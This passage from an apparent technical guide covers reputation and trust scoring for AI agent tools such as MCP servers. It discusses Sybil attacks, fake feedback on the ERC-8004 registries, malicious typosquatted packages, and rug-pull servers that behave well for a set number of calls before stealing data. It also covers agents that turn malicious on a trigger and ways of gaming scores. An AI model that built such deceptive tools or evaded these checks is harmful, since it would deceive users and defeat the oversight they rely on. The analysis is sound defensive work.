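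A direct test sets a task that uses resources, such as a puzzle that takes a minute of computing. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest acceptable member can solve ten puzzles at once and pass as ten members. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of members by reusing the same computer for each one.

Vouching is no safer, because if the network accepts anyone with q vouchers, an attacker who controls q accepted names can use them to admit any number of others. Even a weak attacker can gain extra names when members test newcomers at different times. If 1,000 honest members do this and 10 vouchers are enough, the attacker can present a different name to each group of 10 and end up with 100 names. Douceur concludes that, without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under the unrealistic conditions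 that everyone has nearly equal resources and all members test all names at the same moment.

An attacker who copies a name or buys an account needs fewer identities. A copied name borrows the history of a tool that users already trust. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers to identify how malicious servers could reach users, and assigned the largest share, 34 per cent, to near-identical names in package registries. Because they studied guides rather than recorded attacks, this figure doesn't measure how often copied names succeed. They also found that 73 per cent of the guides told readers to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity, so a reader who mistypes or misreads a name has no second chance to notice.

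An attacker who buys or steals an established account gets its genuine name and history. Checking the name won't reveal the takeover, so a scorer has to watch for signs of a new owner, such as a change of signing key, payment details or host.

### ERC-8004, a public reputation registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registries that give AI agents public identities and let anyone leave feedback on them. The registries run on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls, and the first opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Some registered agents offer MCP servers, and a feedback record can name the MCP tool the reviewer used. The registries are therefore a large natural test of open ratings for AI services.

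For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file that declared at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
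| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged accounts wrote nearly all the feedback. On Base, removing the flagged reviews usually leaves an agent with no rating. Reviewers do not have to show that they have dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues checked whether Base reviewers had paid for services without saying so, but found that only 6.2 per cent had made any payment of the kind used by the main agent-payment system. Reviewers of free services would also have no payments, so this is stronger evidence that proof is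 missing than that the reviews are fraudulent.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as Sybils based only on whether their accounts trace back to the same first source of money. An exchange or platform can also fund many unrelated customers, so some flagged reviewers may be independent people. This is less likely in the largest groups, which moved through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels. Some of those reviews could come from an automated rating service run without intent to deceive, but a scorer should still count that service's reviews as one opinion.

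Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, reviews flagged as fake had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. The study does not establish whether the distorted scores caused anyone to lose money.

An attacker needs very few records to change a score, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and accepts almost any number. To move an average of m over n ratings to a target τ, the attacker submits a single rating of

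(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Even if the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, one perfect rating would lift the median agent to 90. Submitting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments.

The only built-in defence is a rule that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it, which they can get around with a second account. Each identity is also a token that its owner can sell, and the feedback is attached to the token's number, so the buyer gets the ratings. The designers expected separate services to filter reviewers and calculate trust scores, rather than have people rely on the raw average, but those services would start from the same feedback.

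The registry handles corrections well. A reviewer can revoke feedback but not delete it, and anyone can attach a response, so a wrongly accused publisher can reply alongside the accusation.

Xiong and colleagues recommend giving each label a fixed scale, using a median or trimmed average for scores, and requiring feedback to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. They would also make influence more expensive as the money at stake grows, limit it per person or funding source rather than per account, and hide agents that are only placeholders. Requiring evidence seems the most useful for recording incidents, since it would exclude most current feedback without anyone having to guess who is a Sybil.

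### Verified identity

An authority that checks who is behind an account can make it harder to start over under a new name or to create many fake accounts. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but warns that someone has to confirm that each person gets just one identity, which in practice means manual or in-person checks. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

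Maloyan and Namiot compare three ways to organise such an authority for MCP. The last column adds how each would affect a publisher who wants several names.

| Model | Advantage | Drawback | Can one publisher get several names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central: one body certifies everyone | Simple, and easy to revoke | A single point of failure | Only by deceiving that body |
| Federated: several bodies recognise one another's certificates | Distributed and flexible | Hard to coordinate | Yes, one from each body, unless they compare applicants |
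| Web of trust: publishers vouch for one another | No central body | Complicated for users | Yes, without limit, once the attacker controls enough vouchers |

They choose the federated model, in which companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains certify the publishers in their own ecosystems. A commercial publisher would prove control of an internet domain. An open-source developer would link a package account and verify the maintainer's identity. The domain check protects well against copied names, because only Postmark's owner can prove control of Postmark's domain, but it does little against new names, since anyone can buy another domain for a few dollars.

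The proposal would revoke a hijacked publisher's certificate within four hours in an emergency and within 24 hours otherwise. That would have helped Larkmail's users only a little, because the thief went unnoticed for 49 days.

Verification also reduces privacy, and some honest developers don't want to publish under their legal names. Friedman and Resnick describe a compromise called a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary confirms that a person has not had one before, then signs a new identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Users can then tell that the publisher has only one such name in that marketplace, without anyone learning whose it is. Someone must still check each applicant, and the scheme cannot stop an owner from selling the name.

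A verified name gives investigators someone to hold responsible, but it isn't evidence that the publisher is honest. Koi believed that the publisher of the malicious postmark-mcp package had used his real name.

### Fees and deposits

A fee for each new account makes new names expensive without revealing anyone's identity. Friedman and Resnick show why one fee rarely suits everybody. In their example, each unit of money matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee has to be about 111 units to stop a rich player from cheating and starting again under a new name. A poor player, who can expect to earn only about 10 points in total, would not join at that price.

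A deposit is fairer to honest publishers than a fee because they get it back. However, someone has to judge when a publisher forfeits it, and Friedman and Resnick note that a plain fee needs no judge. The deposit also has to be large compared with the theft. If a thief expects to make $10,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of discovery, a deposit deters only if it exceeds $50,000 (10,000 / 0.2), which few hobby developers could pay. The judge should hold the money for some months after a publisher leaves, since discovery can take that long. Deposits also require a reliable appeal, because a falsely accused publisher would lose money as well as reputation.

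### EigenTrust

Instead of keeping fake raters out, a scorer can give them little weight. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a method for file-sharing networks, where some members offered corrupted files. Each member i counts its good downloads from member j, subtracts the bad ones, and calls the result sᵢⱼ. Negative results become zero, and division by the total gives every member the same amount of influence to distribute:

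cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0)

A member's trust t is then the influence it receives from others, weighted by how much trust they have themselves. A fixed share a goes to a few members whom the designers trust from the start, listed in p:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

The computer repeats this calculation until the values stop changing. The pre-trusted members are essential. Suppose that a ring of fake accounts gives all its influence to itself, and let L be the trust that flows in from outsiders. The ring's total trust T must satisfy T = (1 − a)(T + L), so

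T = L(1 − a)/a

If no outsider rates the ring well, L is zero and so is T, whether the ring has 5 accounts or 5,000. But when a is low, even a small L can produce a much larger T. Suppose one real reviewer holds 5 per cent of all trust and gives a tenth of its influence to the ring. L is then 0.005, and with a at 0.1 the ring ends up with 4.5 per cent of all trust, nearly as much as the reviewer. Raising a to 0.5 cuts this to 0.5 per cent, but then the pre-trusted members largely decide the scores.

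Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads in simulations, even when up to 70 per cent of members conspired. But it fits AI tools badly in two ways. It treats members who supply good files as likely to be honest raters, whereas most people who rate tools don't publish any. It also sets negative results to zero, so a tool that stole from a user gets the same score from that user as one they never tried. EigenTrust can therefore help to decide whose reports to investigate quickly, but incidents need a separate record.

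### RepuLink

An endorsement is weak evidence if the endorser loses nothing when it proves wrong. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) proposes RepuLink, a system that makes endorsers share the consequences. It keeps one network of endorsements and another of ratings given after real dealings. A newcomer's starting score depends on its endorsers' scores, so an honest developer can start higher if established publishers know and endorse it. A developer with no endorsers starts at zero.

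When a publisher collects negative ratings, RepuLink lowers the scores of its endorsers, then of their endorsers, with a smaller penalty at each step:

π = γE(1 − g) + γ²E²(1 − g) + …

E contains each endorser's weights, which add up to about 1, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The term g falls from 1 towards 0 as negative ratings accumulate. As an invented example, suppose γ is 0.5 and a malicious publisher's 1 − g is 0.8. Someone who endorsed only that publisher gets a penalty of 0.4, and someone who endorsed only that endorser gets 0.2. An endorser who split their weight equally among ten publishers, including this one, would get 0.04. A parallel formula rewards the endorsers of publishers who do well.

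In a simulation, three members each had 60 per cent positive ratings. The one who had endorsed a good member rose to about 0.87 on the study's scale, and the one who had endorsed a bad member fell to about 0.60. Wu and Konstantinidis also tested RepuLink on ratings from two Bitcoin marketplaces, where it ranked reputable users above disreputable ones 81 and 85 per cent of the time, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the best rival methods. The marketplace results are weak evidence that RepuLink would expose malicious tools, because the endorsements came from a different website and the researchers decided who was reputable from the same ratings and endorsements that RepuLink used.

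RepuLink also keeps the history of members who leave, so they cannot return with a clean record. This works only if someone recognises them when they come back, which again requires an identity check.

Its penalty adds up all the negative ratings a publisher receives, whoever wrote them. On a registry like ERC-8004, a rival could buy hundreds of negative ratings for a few dollars and damage both an honest publisher and everyone who had endorsed it. A version for AI tools should base its penalties on confirmed incidents, and should not penalize endorsers when the cause was a stolen account.

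## Combining the evidence into a score and keeping it current

Vetting a tool, tracking its definition, testing its behaviour and searching for incidents produce results on different scales. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. The scorer converts each result to a number from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight that reflects its importance, and adds the products. The weights total 1, so the score also falls between 0 and 1.

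### How a weighted sum hides a theft

A weighted sum, like the plain average in the first section, can rank a dishonest tool above an honest one, even when a reviewer has proved that the dishonest tool steals data. The table uses invented weights and results to compare an honest newcomer with an otherwise excellent email tool that copies messages to a stranger.

| Evidence | Weight | Tool that steals | Honest new tool |
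|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Schema stability | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Output conformance | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Incident history | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The thief ranks higher because the proof of theft can cost it at most 0.2. A published formula has the same fault. SkillFortify, the skill scanner from *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, also calculates a trust score:

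T = 0.3 T_p + 0.3 T_b + 0.2 T_c + 0.2 T_h

T_p measures how well the publisher has proved its identity, T_b reflects the result of the code analysis, T_c covers use and reviews by the community, and T_h covers past flaws and incidents. A skill with the worst possible history and full marks on the other three signals scores 0.80, which is above the 0.75 SkillFortify requires for its top level, "formally verified". If the code analysis also finds a critical violation, T_b falls to 0 and the score falls to 0.50, which is still enough for "community verified".

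Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If incident history has weight w, a tool proven to steal scores 1 − w if it gets zero for incident history and full marks for everything else. To keep that score below 0.25, w must exceed 0.75. But nearly all tools have no recorded incidents, so they would cluster near the top of the scale, and the other evidence would hardly separate them.

The weights also matter most for the tools that are hardest to judge. SkillFortify's developer scored ten invented skills with 100 random sets of weights. On average, the standard deviation of a skill's score was 13 per cent of its mean. The paper puts the figure at 25 per cent or more for skills with mixed evidence, but this conflicts with the maximum of 17 per cent it gives for all ten skills. It recommends that each organisation choose its own weights.

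One argument for SkillFortify's formula is that it is monotonic, meaning better evidence never lowers the score, so developers aren't penalized for signing a package or fixing a flaw. But a formula can be monotonic without letting good evidence offset a theft. If a confirmed theft sets the score to zero, better uptime leaves it at zero.

SkillFortify is stricter about dependencies. It multiplies a skill's own score by the lowest score among its dependencies, so good dependencies can't make up for a bad one. For example, a skill with a score of 0.90 whose lowest-scoring dependency has 0.40 gets 0.36. A scorer could treat a tool's own incident record the same way.

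### Gates, separate scores and a lower bound

A gate is a rule that the scorer applies before any arithmetic. If a second reviewer has confirmed that a version is malicious, the scorer blocks that version regardless of its uptime. If someone files a serious report with checkable evidence, the scorer suspends the tool until someone has reviewed it.

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a defence for agents built into web browsers, uses a gate based on a tool's origin. The gate labels a tool red, or untrusted, if the tool has no verified origin or if monitoring has recorded a violation. Nothing the tool declares about itself can offset a missing origin. However, the gate can't stop an attacker who shares an origin with legitimate tools, because every tool that registers there receives a valid credential. The publisher of postmark-mcp would probably have passed a similar check, since he owned the account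 he published from.

A gate also makes a false accusation more harmful, because one wrong finding removes a legitimate tool completely. The second review and the appeal described in the previous section therefore matter more with a gate than with a weighted sum.

The scorer reports two scores for each tool that passes the gates. The honesty score is the chance that this version of the tool is not malicious, and the reliability score is the share of calls on which the tool does its job. An agent can exclude tools with low honesty scores and then choose the most reliable of the rest.

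Each score should be a lower confidence bound instead of an average, so that a tool scores high only when enough evidence supports it. Suppose a new email tool has delivered 9 of 9 messages and an older one 175 of 200. The method described below gives the new tool an average of 0.91 and the older tool 0.87. But nine messages are little evidence, and there is a 95 per cent probability only that the new tool's true delivery rate is above 0.74. For the older tool, the same bound is about 0.83. The lower bound therefore ranks the older tool first until the new one has a longer record.

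### The Beta model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a standard way to turn a record of good and bad outcomes into a score. They designed it for online trade, where strangers have to decide whether to deal with each other.

Let p be the unknown chance that a tool's next outcome is good. Before any evidence, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of a particular series of r good and s bad outcomes is

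pʳ(1 − p)ˢ

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each value of p after the evidence is proportional to this expression. Statisticians call the resulting curve a Beta distribution and write it Beta(r + 1, s + 1). With no evidence it is Beta(1, 1), a flat line. Its average is the score:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The curve narrows as evidence accumulates, and the scorer can read the lower bound from it. If there are no bad outcomes, the 95 per cent lower bound is 0.05 raised to the power 1/(r + 1).

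The malicious version of postmark-mcp followed 15 clean ones. If a scorer counts each clean release as one good outcome, the package's score before the theft is 16/17, or 0.94, with a lower bound of 0.83. Counting the proven theft as one bad release would lower the score by only 0.05, to 16/18, or 0.89.

Jøsang and Ismail's model allows a piece of feedback to carry any weight, and they suggest giving more weight to higher-value transactions so that nobody can build a reputation from trivial ones. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by rating each other. Similarly, a tool could earn a good record on harmless test messages and steal only when it handles a valuable one.

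If the scorer counts the postmark-mcp theft as 50 bad outcomes, the score falls to 16/67, or 0.24. The publisher would need 35 more clean releases to return to 0.50 and 800 to return to 0.94.

Scorers can combine records from several users by adding up the good and bad outcomes, provided that nobody's evidence enters twice. Jøsang and Ismail also discount each record by the reputation of the person who supplied it. If a reviewer has R good and S bad past reports, the r good outcomes in the reviewer's new report count as

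2Rr / [(S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R]

If a reviewer with eight accurate reports and no bad ones describes ten clean calls, those calls count as 160/40, or four. A reviewer with no past reports adds nothing, so 500 new accounts praising a tool would not change its score. But the discount would also reduce a first-time reviewer's true report of theft to zero. Reports of theft should therefore go to someone who can check the evidence, instead of being counted as ratings.

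### Extra weight for bad outcomes

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives bad outcomes extra weight in every update. It monitors groups of AI agents that work together, in which one agent may behave well until a trigger makes it malicious. A good outcome adds ω to the first number in the Beta distribution, and a bad outcome adds ω × Ψ to the second. The factor ω is larger for sensitive tasks, and Ψ is a penalty much greater than 1. Trust therefore grows slowly and can collapse after one bad act. If an agent's score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts it off from the others.

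With ω at 1 and Ψ at 50, postmark-mcp's score of 0.24 would lead to isolation. However, the penalty has less effect as the clean record grows. After 20 clean releases, the theft would leave a score of 21/72, or 0.29. After 21, only six more than postmark-mcp had, it would leave 22/73, or just over 0.30, and the tool would stay connected. If the scorer counts calls instead of releases, a tool with 1,000 clean calls would have a score of 1,001/1,052, or 0.95, after the theft. A penalty can slow a suspicious tool's recovery, but only a gate can prevent a long clean record from outweighing a confirmed theft.

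DynaTrust replaces an isolated agent with a copy that has the same role, an empty memory and a clean trust record. This makes sense if an attacker has corrupted the agent's memory, but restarting a malicious tool would run the same code again, so the user needs an earlier clean version or a different tool. In tests with five ordinary coding tasks for every adversarial one, DynaTrust blocked more than 86 per cent of the malicious behaviour. Those tests covered cooperating agents, so they don't show how well DynaTrust's penalty would work on third-party tools.

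*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the Beta model only to decide when to raise trust. It gives users, agents and outside services numbered trust levels that determine which information they may read and act on. A service that misuses information loses trust at once. To gain trust, a service needs a Beta score above a high threshold, such as 0.98, and a separate verifier must then approve the promotion. The score gives more weight to how the service handles sensitive information.

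If every outcome has equal weight, a service needs 49 clean operations for its average to exceed 0.98, and 148 for its lower bound to do so. Applying SAFEFLOW's threshold to the lower bound instead of the average would be considerably safer, although a patient attacker could still complete 148 harmless operations.

### What a clean run does and doesn't limit

Statisticians have a shortcut for a record with no bad outcomes. If each call independently does harm with probability p, the chance of n clean calls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5 per cent are implausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

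p ≤ 3/n

After 300 clean calls, the risk per call would be at most about 1 per cent.

This limit assumes that the calls are independent and that the publisher does not choose when to strike. A malicious publisher can break both assumptions. The calls are not independent, for example, if the tool steals only from certain messages. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested servers that behave well for a set number of calls and then turn malicious. If that number is 300, the shortcut gives a risk of 1 per cent for the next call, when the true risk is 100 per cent. The attacks succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time on average, and 42.7 per cent with a monitor that had learned each server's normal behaviour during the clean period.

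A user can recover part of the guarantee through random audits. Suppose a tool sent 10,000 emails last month, and a company checks 300 of them, picked at random from its mail log, and finds no hidden recipients. At most about 1 per cent of last month's emails then had a hidden recipient. This holds however the publisher chose its targets, because the company picked its random sample after the tool had acted. The audit doesn't cover next month, when the publisher may behave differently.

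### Harm that nobody catches

All these calculations assume that the scorer knows which outcomes were bad. Suppose a tool behaves honestly on 80 per cent of calls and the user catches 10 per cent of the bad ones. If every uncaught theft counts as a success, the score settles at

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.98

More calls don't correct this error. They move the confidence bound closer to 0.98, which makes the wrong score look more certain.

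Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, analyse a slightly different score. In their model, a seller sometimes describes a faulty product as a good one. Buyers see a public score that rises when the seller admits a fault and falls when someone detects a lie. An undetected lie leaves the score where it was. If the seller lies about a share u of faulty products and buyers detect a share γ of the lies, the score settles at

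(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

If a share u = 0.2 of a tool's calls are bad and a share γ = 0.1 of those are detected, the score is 0.80/0.82, or 0.976. When bad calls are rare, leaving uncaught harm out of the record is therefore only slightly better than counting it as success. The table shows that the difference grows when bad calls are common, at the same detection rate.

| Bad calls | True honesty rate | Score if uncaught harm counts as success | Score if uncaught harm leaves no record |
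|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.976 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 76% | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The right-hand score exaggerates honesty the most in the last row, where a tool that misbehaves on three calls out of four still appears to be honest 75% of the time.

Someone who knows the detection rate can correct the score. If r is the score in the right-hand column, the true share of bad calls is

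(1 − r) / (1 − (1 − γ)r)

With r at 0.976 and γ at 0.1, this gives the 20 per cent that the score did not show. But a scorer who wrongly believes that users catch 30 per cent of thefts would calculate about 8 per cent. A scorer can estimate γ by running test tools with known hidden effects and counting how many the monitoring catches. This estimate will probably be too high for real attackers, who can use methods the tester hasn't thought of.

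Arcaklioglu and Eksin also examine whether a dishonest seller gains by repeatedly building up a good score and then lying often until it falls. They find that, when the score adjusts slowly, the seller does at least as well by holding it at one well-chosen level. Cycles do earn more when demand is seasonal. In their standard example, the seller makes a sale in 42 per cent of periods if buyers take the score at face value and in 30 per cent if buyers correct for undetected lies. When buyers make this correction, the seller does best by always being honest or always lying, and gains nothing from managing the score.

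Rug pulls could still be profitable despite this result. In the model, each lie can win one sale, and the seller stays in business forever, so a single burst of lies hardly affects the long-run average. A tool's publisher, however, may need only one valuable theft to make a profit.

### New versions and old evidence

Evidence about one version of a tool applies only partly to the next. Most of the code is usually the same, so a complete reset would waste what the scorer has learned. But a single new line can make the tool malicious, so a partial reset keeps only a share κ of the old good and bad outcomes. The shares below are invented, and each scorer would have to adjust them with experience.

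| Change | Share of evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| Corrected wording, after review | 0.9 |
| New code with the same authority | 0.5 |
| Wider authority, such as a new bcc field | 0.25 |
| New owner or host | 0 |

With a remote server, the scorer often can't tell when the code has changed, but it can give older evidence less weight. Jøsang and Ismail multiply all past outcomes by a factor λ between 0 and 1 each time a new outcome arrives. If λ is 1, all outcomes count equally, and if it is 0, only the latest counts. Any λ below 1 limits how much trust a publisher can build up. With λ at 0.98, even an endless clean record counts for no more than 50 recent outcomes, which keeps the average at or below 0.98 and the lower bound at or below 0.94.

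Good outcomes should fade with age, but a confirmed theft should stay in force until a reviewer lifts it. If thefts aged with the same λ, one that counts as 50 bad outcomes would shrink to about seven after 100 clean calls and to less than one after 200, which a busy tool could complete in an afternoon.

SkillFortify lowers a skill's trust score the longer its publisher goes without an update. After d days without one, it multiplies the score by e^(−0.01d), which halves the score about every 69 days. A skill that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.35 after 90 days and to 0.14 after 180. An update resets d to zero, and SkillFortify then re-evaluates all four kinds of evidence.

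*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* justifies the decay by arguing that neglected software accumulates unpatched flaws. This security concern is fair, but the rule conflicts with any attempt to reward stability. A finished, harmless skill that never changes would leave the "formally verified" level after 13 days and drop to the lowest level, "unsigned", after 123 days, even if its signature were still valid. In a simulation, skills with weekly updates scored above 0.70 for the full 180 days. Like the freshness score described under schema stability, the decay therefore rewards unnecessary updates, each of which is another chance to add something malicious. Under this rule, the release that made postmark-mcp malicious would have restarted the decay period.

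The decay also makes missing information count against a tool, because the score falls towards zero, the score a tool with the worst evidence would get. Ageing in the Beta model instead moves the average back towards its starting value and widens the uncertainty.

The two rules don't conflict if the scorer estimates security and honesty separately. The security estimate should use the time since the last patch, ideally together with a check for known flaws in the tool's dependencies. The honesty estimate should use the time since someone last checked the tool, which only another check should reset.

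### Detecting a change between checks

A long clean record can hide a recent change. If a tool with 5,000 good outcomes begins to fail on every call, its Beta average is still 0.98 after 100 failures. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a running total that reacts faster because it never drops below zero, so old good behaviour can't build up credit. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud in Sparse Rating*, applies a version for outcomes that are either good or bad:

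S_new = max(0, S_old + Λ)

Here p₀ is the normal rate of good outcomes and p₁ is the lower rate that the detector is meant to detect. Λ is ln(p₁/p₀) for a good outcome and ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] for a bad one. With Butt's values of 0.90 and 0.70, a good outcome subtracts 0.25 from the total and a bad one adds 1.10. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches 3.0, for example after three bad outcomes in a row. Butt then caps the score at 0.30 and never removes the flag.

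These values suit traders, because even honest traders get some bad ratings. They would not detect theft that users rarely notice. If users catch 10 per cent of thefts, a tool that steals on every call produces 10 per cent bad outcomes, which is the detector's normal rate. To monitor for theft, the scorer needs a much stricter baseline. With p₀ at 0.999 and p₁ at 0.99, a bad outcome adds 2.30 and a good one subtracts only 0.009. Two unexplained recipients then trigger the alarm if no more than 177 clean emails separate them.

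Butt tested the method on Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace with 35,592 ratings of 5,881 traders, after replacing a fifth of the traders with simulated attackers. The detector ranked a random honest trader above a random attacker about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a simple moving average. It was limited mainly by a lack of data, since half of the traders had received at most two ratings. Depending on the strategy, only 19 to 59 per cent of attackers received enough ratings to be flagged. The detector needed a median of between 3 and 18 ratings to flag those attackers.

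A better formula wouldn't help much when ratings are scarce. Butt calculates that with only two good-or-bad ratings per trader, no method can exceed an F1 score of 0.451 in detecting attackers who behave well 70 per cent of the time. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector would score 1. This limit matters a great deal for a remote tool that only two users have reviewed, but less for a popular local tool, which can produce thousands of logged calls a week.

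Butt did not test attackers who watch their own scores and slow down before triggering an alert. The method also needs an initial period of honest behavior for comparison, so it can't detect a tool that was malicious from its first version, as most of the malicious components in OX Security's data appear to have been.

### One email tool from approval to incident

Suppose a company is considering fernmail-mcp, a fictional email tool that runs on the company's own computers. The scorer uses the Beta model for reliability because lost emails are usually visible and nobody benefits from choosing when they are lost. For honesty, the scorer updates the odds of malice with likelihood ratios, as in the section on vetting, because the publisher can choose when to attack and many thefts go unnoticed.

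**Approval.** Perhaps 0.16 to 2 per cent of the tools in the registry are malicious. To be cautious, the scorer starts at the upper end, with odds of 2/98, or 0.0204. A reviewer compares the code with the description and finds no undeclared effects. In the vetting section's figures, undeclared effects appeared in 73 per cent of malicious skills and 2.8 per cent of tools in general, so finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.27/0.972, or 0.28. The odds become 0.0204 × 0.28 = 0.0057, a 0.57 per cent chance of malice. The tool also passes an automated scan, but the scorer doesn't count that separately because the scanner reads the same code.

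In 200 test calls, 198 messages arrive correctly. This gives a Beta(199, 3) distribution with a mean of 0.985 and a lower bound of 0.969. The tool enters service with an honesty score of 99.4 per cent and a reliability score of 96.9 per cent.

In two months of use, the tool sends 3,000 emails, of which 2,970 arrive correctly. The mail log shows no unrequested recipients. The scorer assumes a 60 per cent chance that a malicious email tool would have been detected in the log by now, and ignores the small chance of a false alarm, so the clean log has a likelihood ratio of 0.4. The odds fall to 0.0057 × 0.4 = 0.0023, and the honesty score rises to 99.8 per cent. The reliability record is now Beta(3169, 33), with a lower bound of 98.7 per cent.

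**Update.** Version 1.1 adds an optional bcc field. This widens the tool's authority, so the scorer suspends it and keeps a quarter of the old evidence. For honesty, the scorer mixes the old chance of malice with the starting one:

0.25 × 0.23% + 0.75 × 2% = 1.56%

The honesty score drops to 98.4 per cent. For reliability, the 3,168 good and 32 bad outcomes become 792 and 8, which lowers the bound to 98.2 per cent. A reviewer then compares the new code with its description and again finds no undeclared effects, but has missed something. The odds fall from 0.0158 to 0.0158 × 0.28 = 0.0044, the honesty score returns to 99.6 per cent, and the tool goes back into service.

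**Anomaly.** Over the next two weeks, the tool sends 600 emails, and 597 reach the right customer. It also sends a copy of one email to an address that the agent never supplied. This raises the stricter CUSUM total to 2.30, just below the alarm threshold. The total falls to 1.94 after 40 clean emails, but a second unexplained copy raises it to 4.24, and the scorer suspends the tool.

The address might be an innocent archive. The scorer assumes that two such copies would appear within two weeks for 40 per cent of malicious email tools and 1 per cent of honest ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 40. The odds of malice become 0.0044 × 40 = 0.177, or a 15 per cent chance. The honesty score falls to 85.0 per cent, while the reliability score rises to 98.7 per cent because almost every customer received the right message.

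A reviewer finds that version 1.1 downloads an extra module after installation, and that this module sends a stranger copies of messages that contain password-reset links. A second reviewer reproduces the finding from the saved file. Version 1.1 now fails the gate, so the scorer blocks it permanently, sets its honesty score to 0, and suspends the publisher's other tools pending new checks.

| Stage | Chance of malice | Honesty score | Reliability score | Status |
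|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 2.00% | 98.0% | 5.0% | Not approved |
| Approval | 0.57% | 99.4% | 96.9% | In use |
| Two months of use | 0.23% | 99.8% | 98.7% | In use |
| Update, before review | 1.56% | 98.4% | 98.2% | Suspended |
| Update, after review | 0.44% | 99.6% | 98.2% | In use |
| Anomaly | 15.0% | 85.0% | 98.7% | Suspended |
| Incident | Confirmed | 0% | 98.7% | Blocked |

The simpler formulas would have scored the tool very differently after the confirmed theft. A plain Beta score over all 3,800 calls would include two bad outcomes and come to 3,799/3,802, or 0.999. If each theft counted as 50 bad outcomes, the score would still be 3,799/3,900, or 0.97. If the tool had perfect uptime and output conformance and a schema stability of at least 0.8, the weighted sum at the start of this section would be at least 0.74, and the tool would rank no lower than the honest newcomer.

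## Deciding what a scored tool may do, and testing the score

A tool with an honesty score of 99.5 per cent has a 0.5 per cent chance of being malicious. Most users would accept that risk for looking up a train time, but few companies would accept it for payroll. So before allowing a call to the tool, the user also has to estimate how much harm the tool could do with that call if it were malicious.

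### Comparing the benefit with the expected loss

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, studied how organisations decide who may see sensitive information. They defined the risk of giving someone access as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage. For a tool call, this leads to a simple rule. Allow the call if

B > p × L

B is the benefit of the call compared with the next best way to do the task. p is the chance that the tool is malicious, which is 1 minus the honesty score. L is the loss if a malicious tool exploits the call as fully as it can. The rule is cautious because it assumes that a malicious tool would attack on this call.

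Cheng and colleagues replace the usual choice between allowing and denying access with three bands. The system allows low-risk access, denies high-risk access, and allows anything in between with precautions such as a sandbox or extra logging. They also suggest giving each person a budget that risky access uses up. Tools need a budget too, because a rule applied to one call at a time can approve a thousand small uploads that together expose a whole customer list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names limits on this kind of accumulation as one of the two main unsolved problems.

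The rule treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million like a certain loss of $100,000. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should also cap L, whatever the tool's score.

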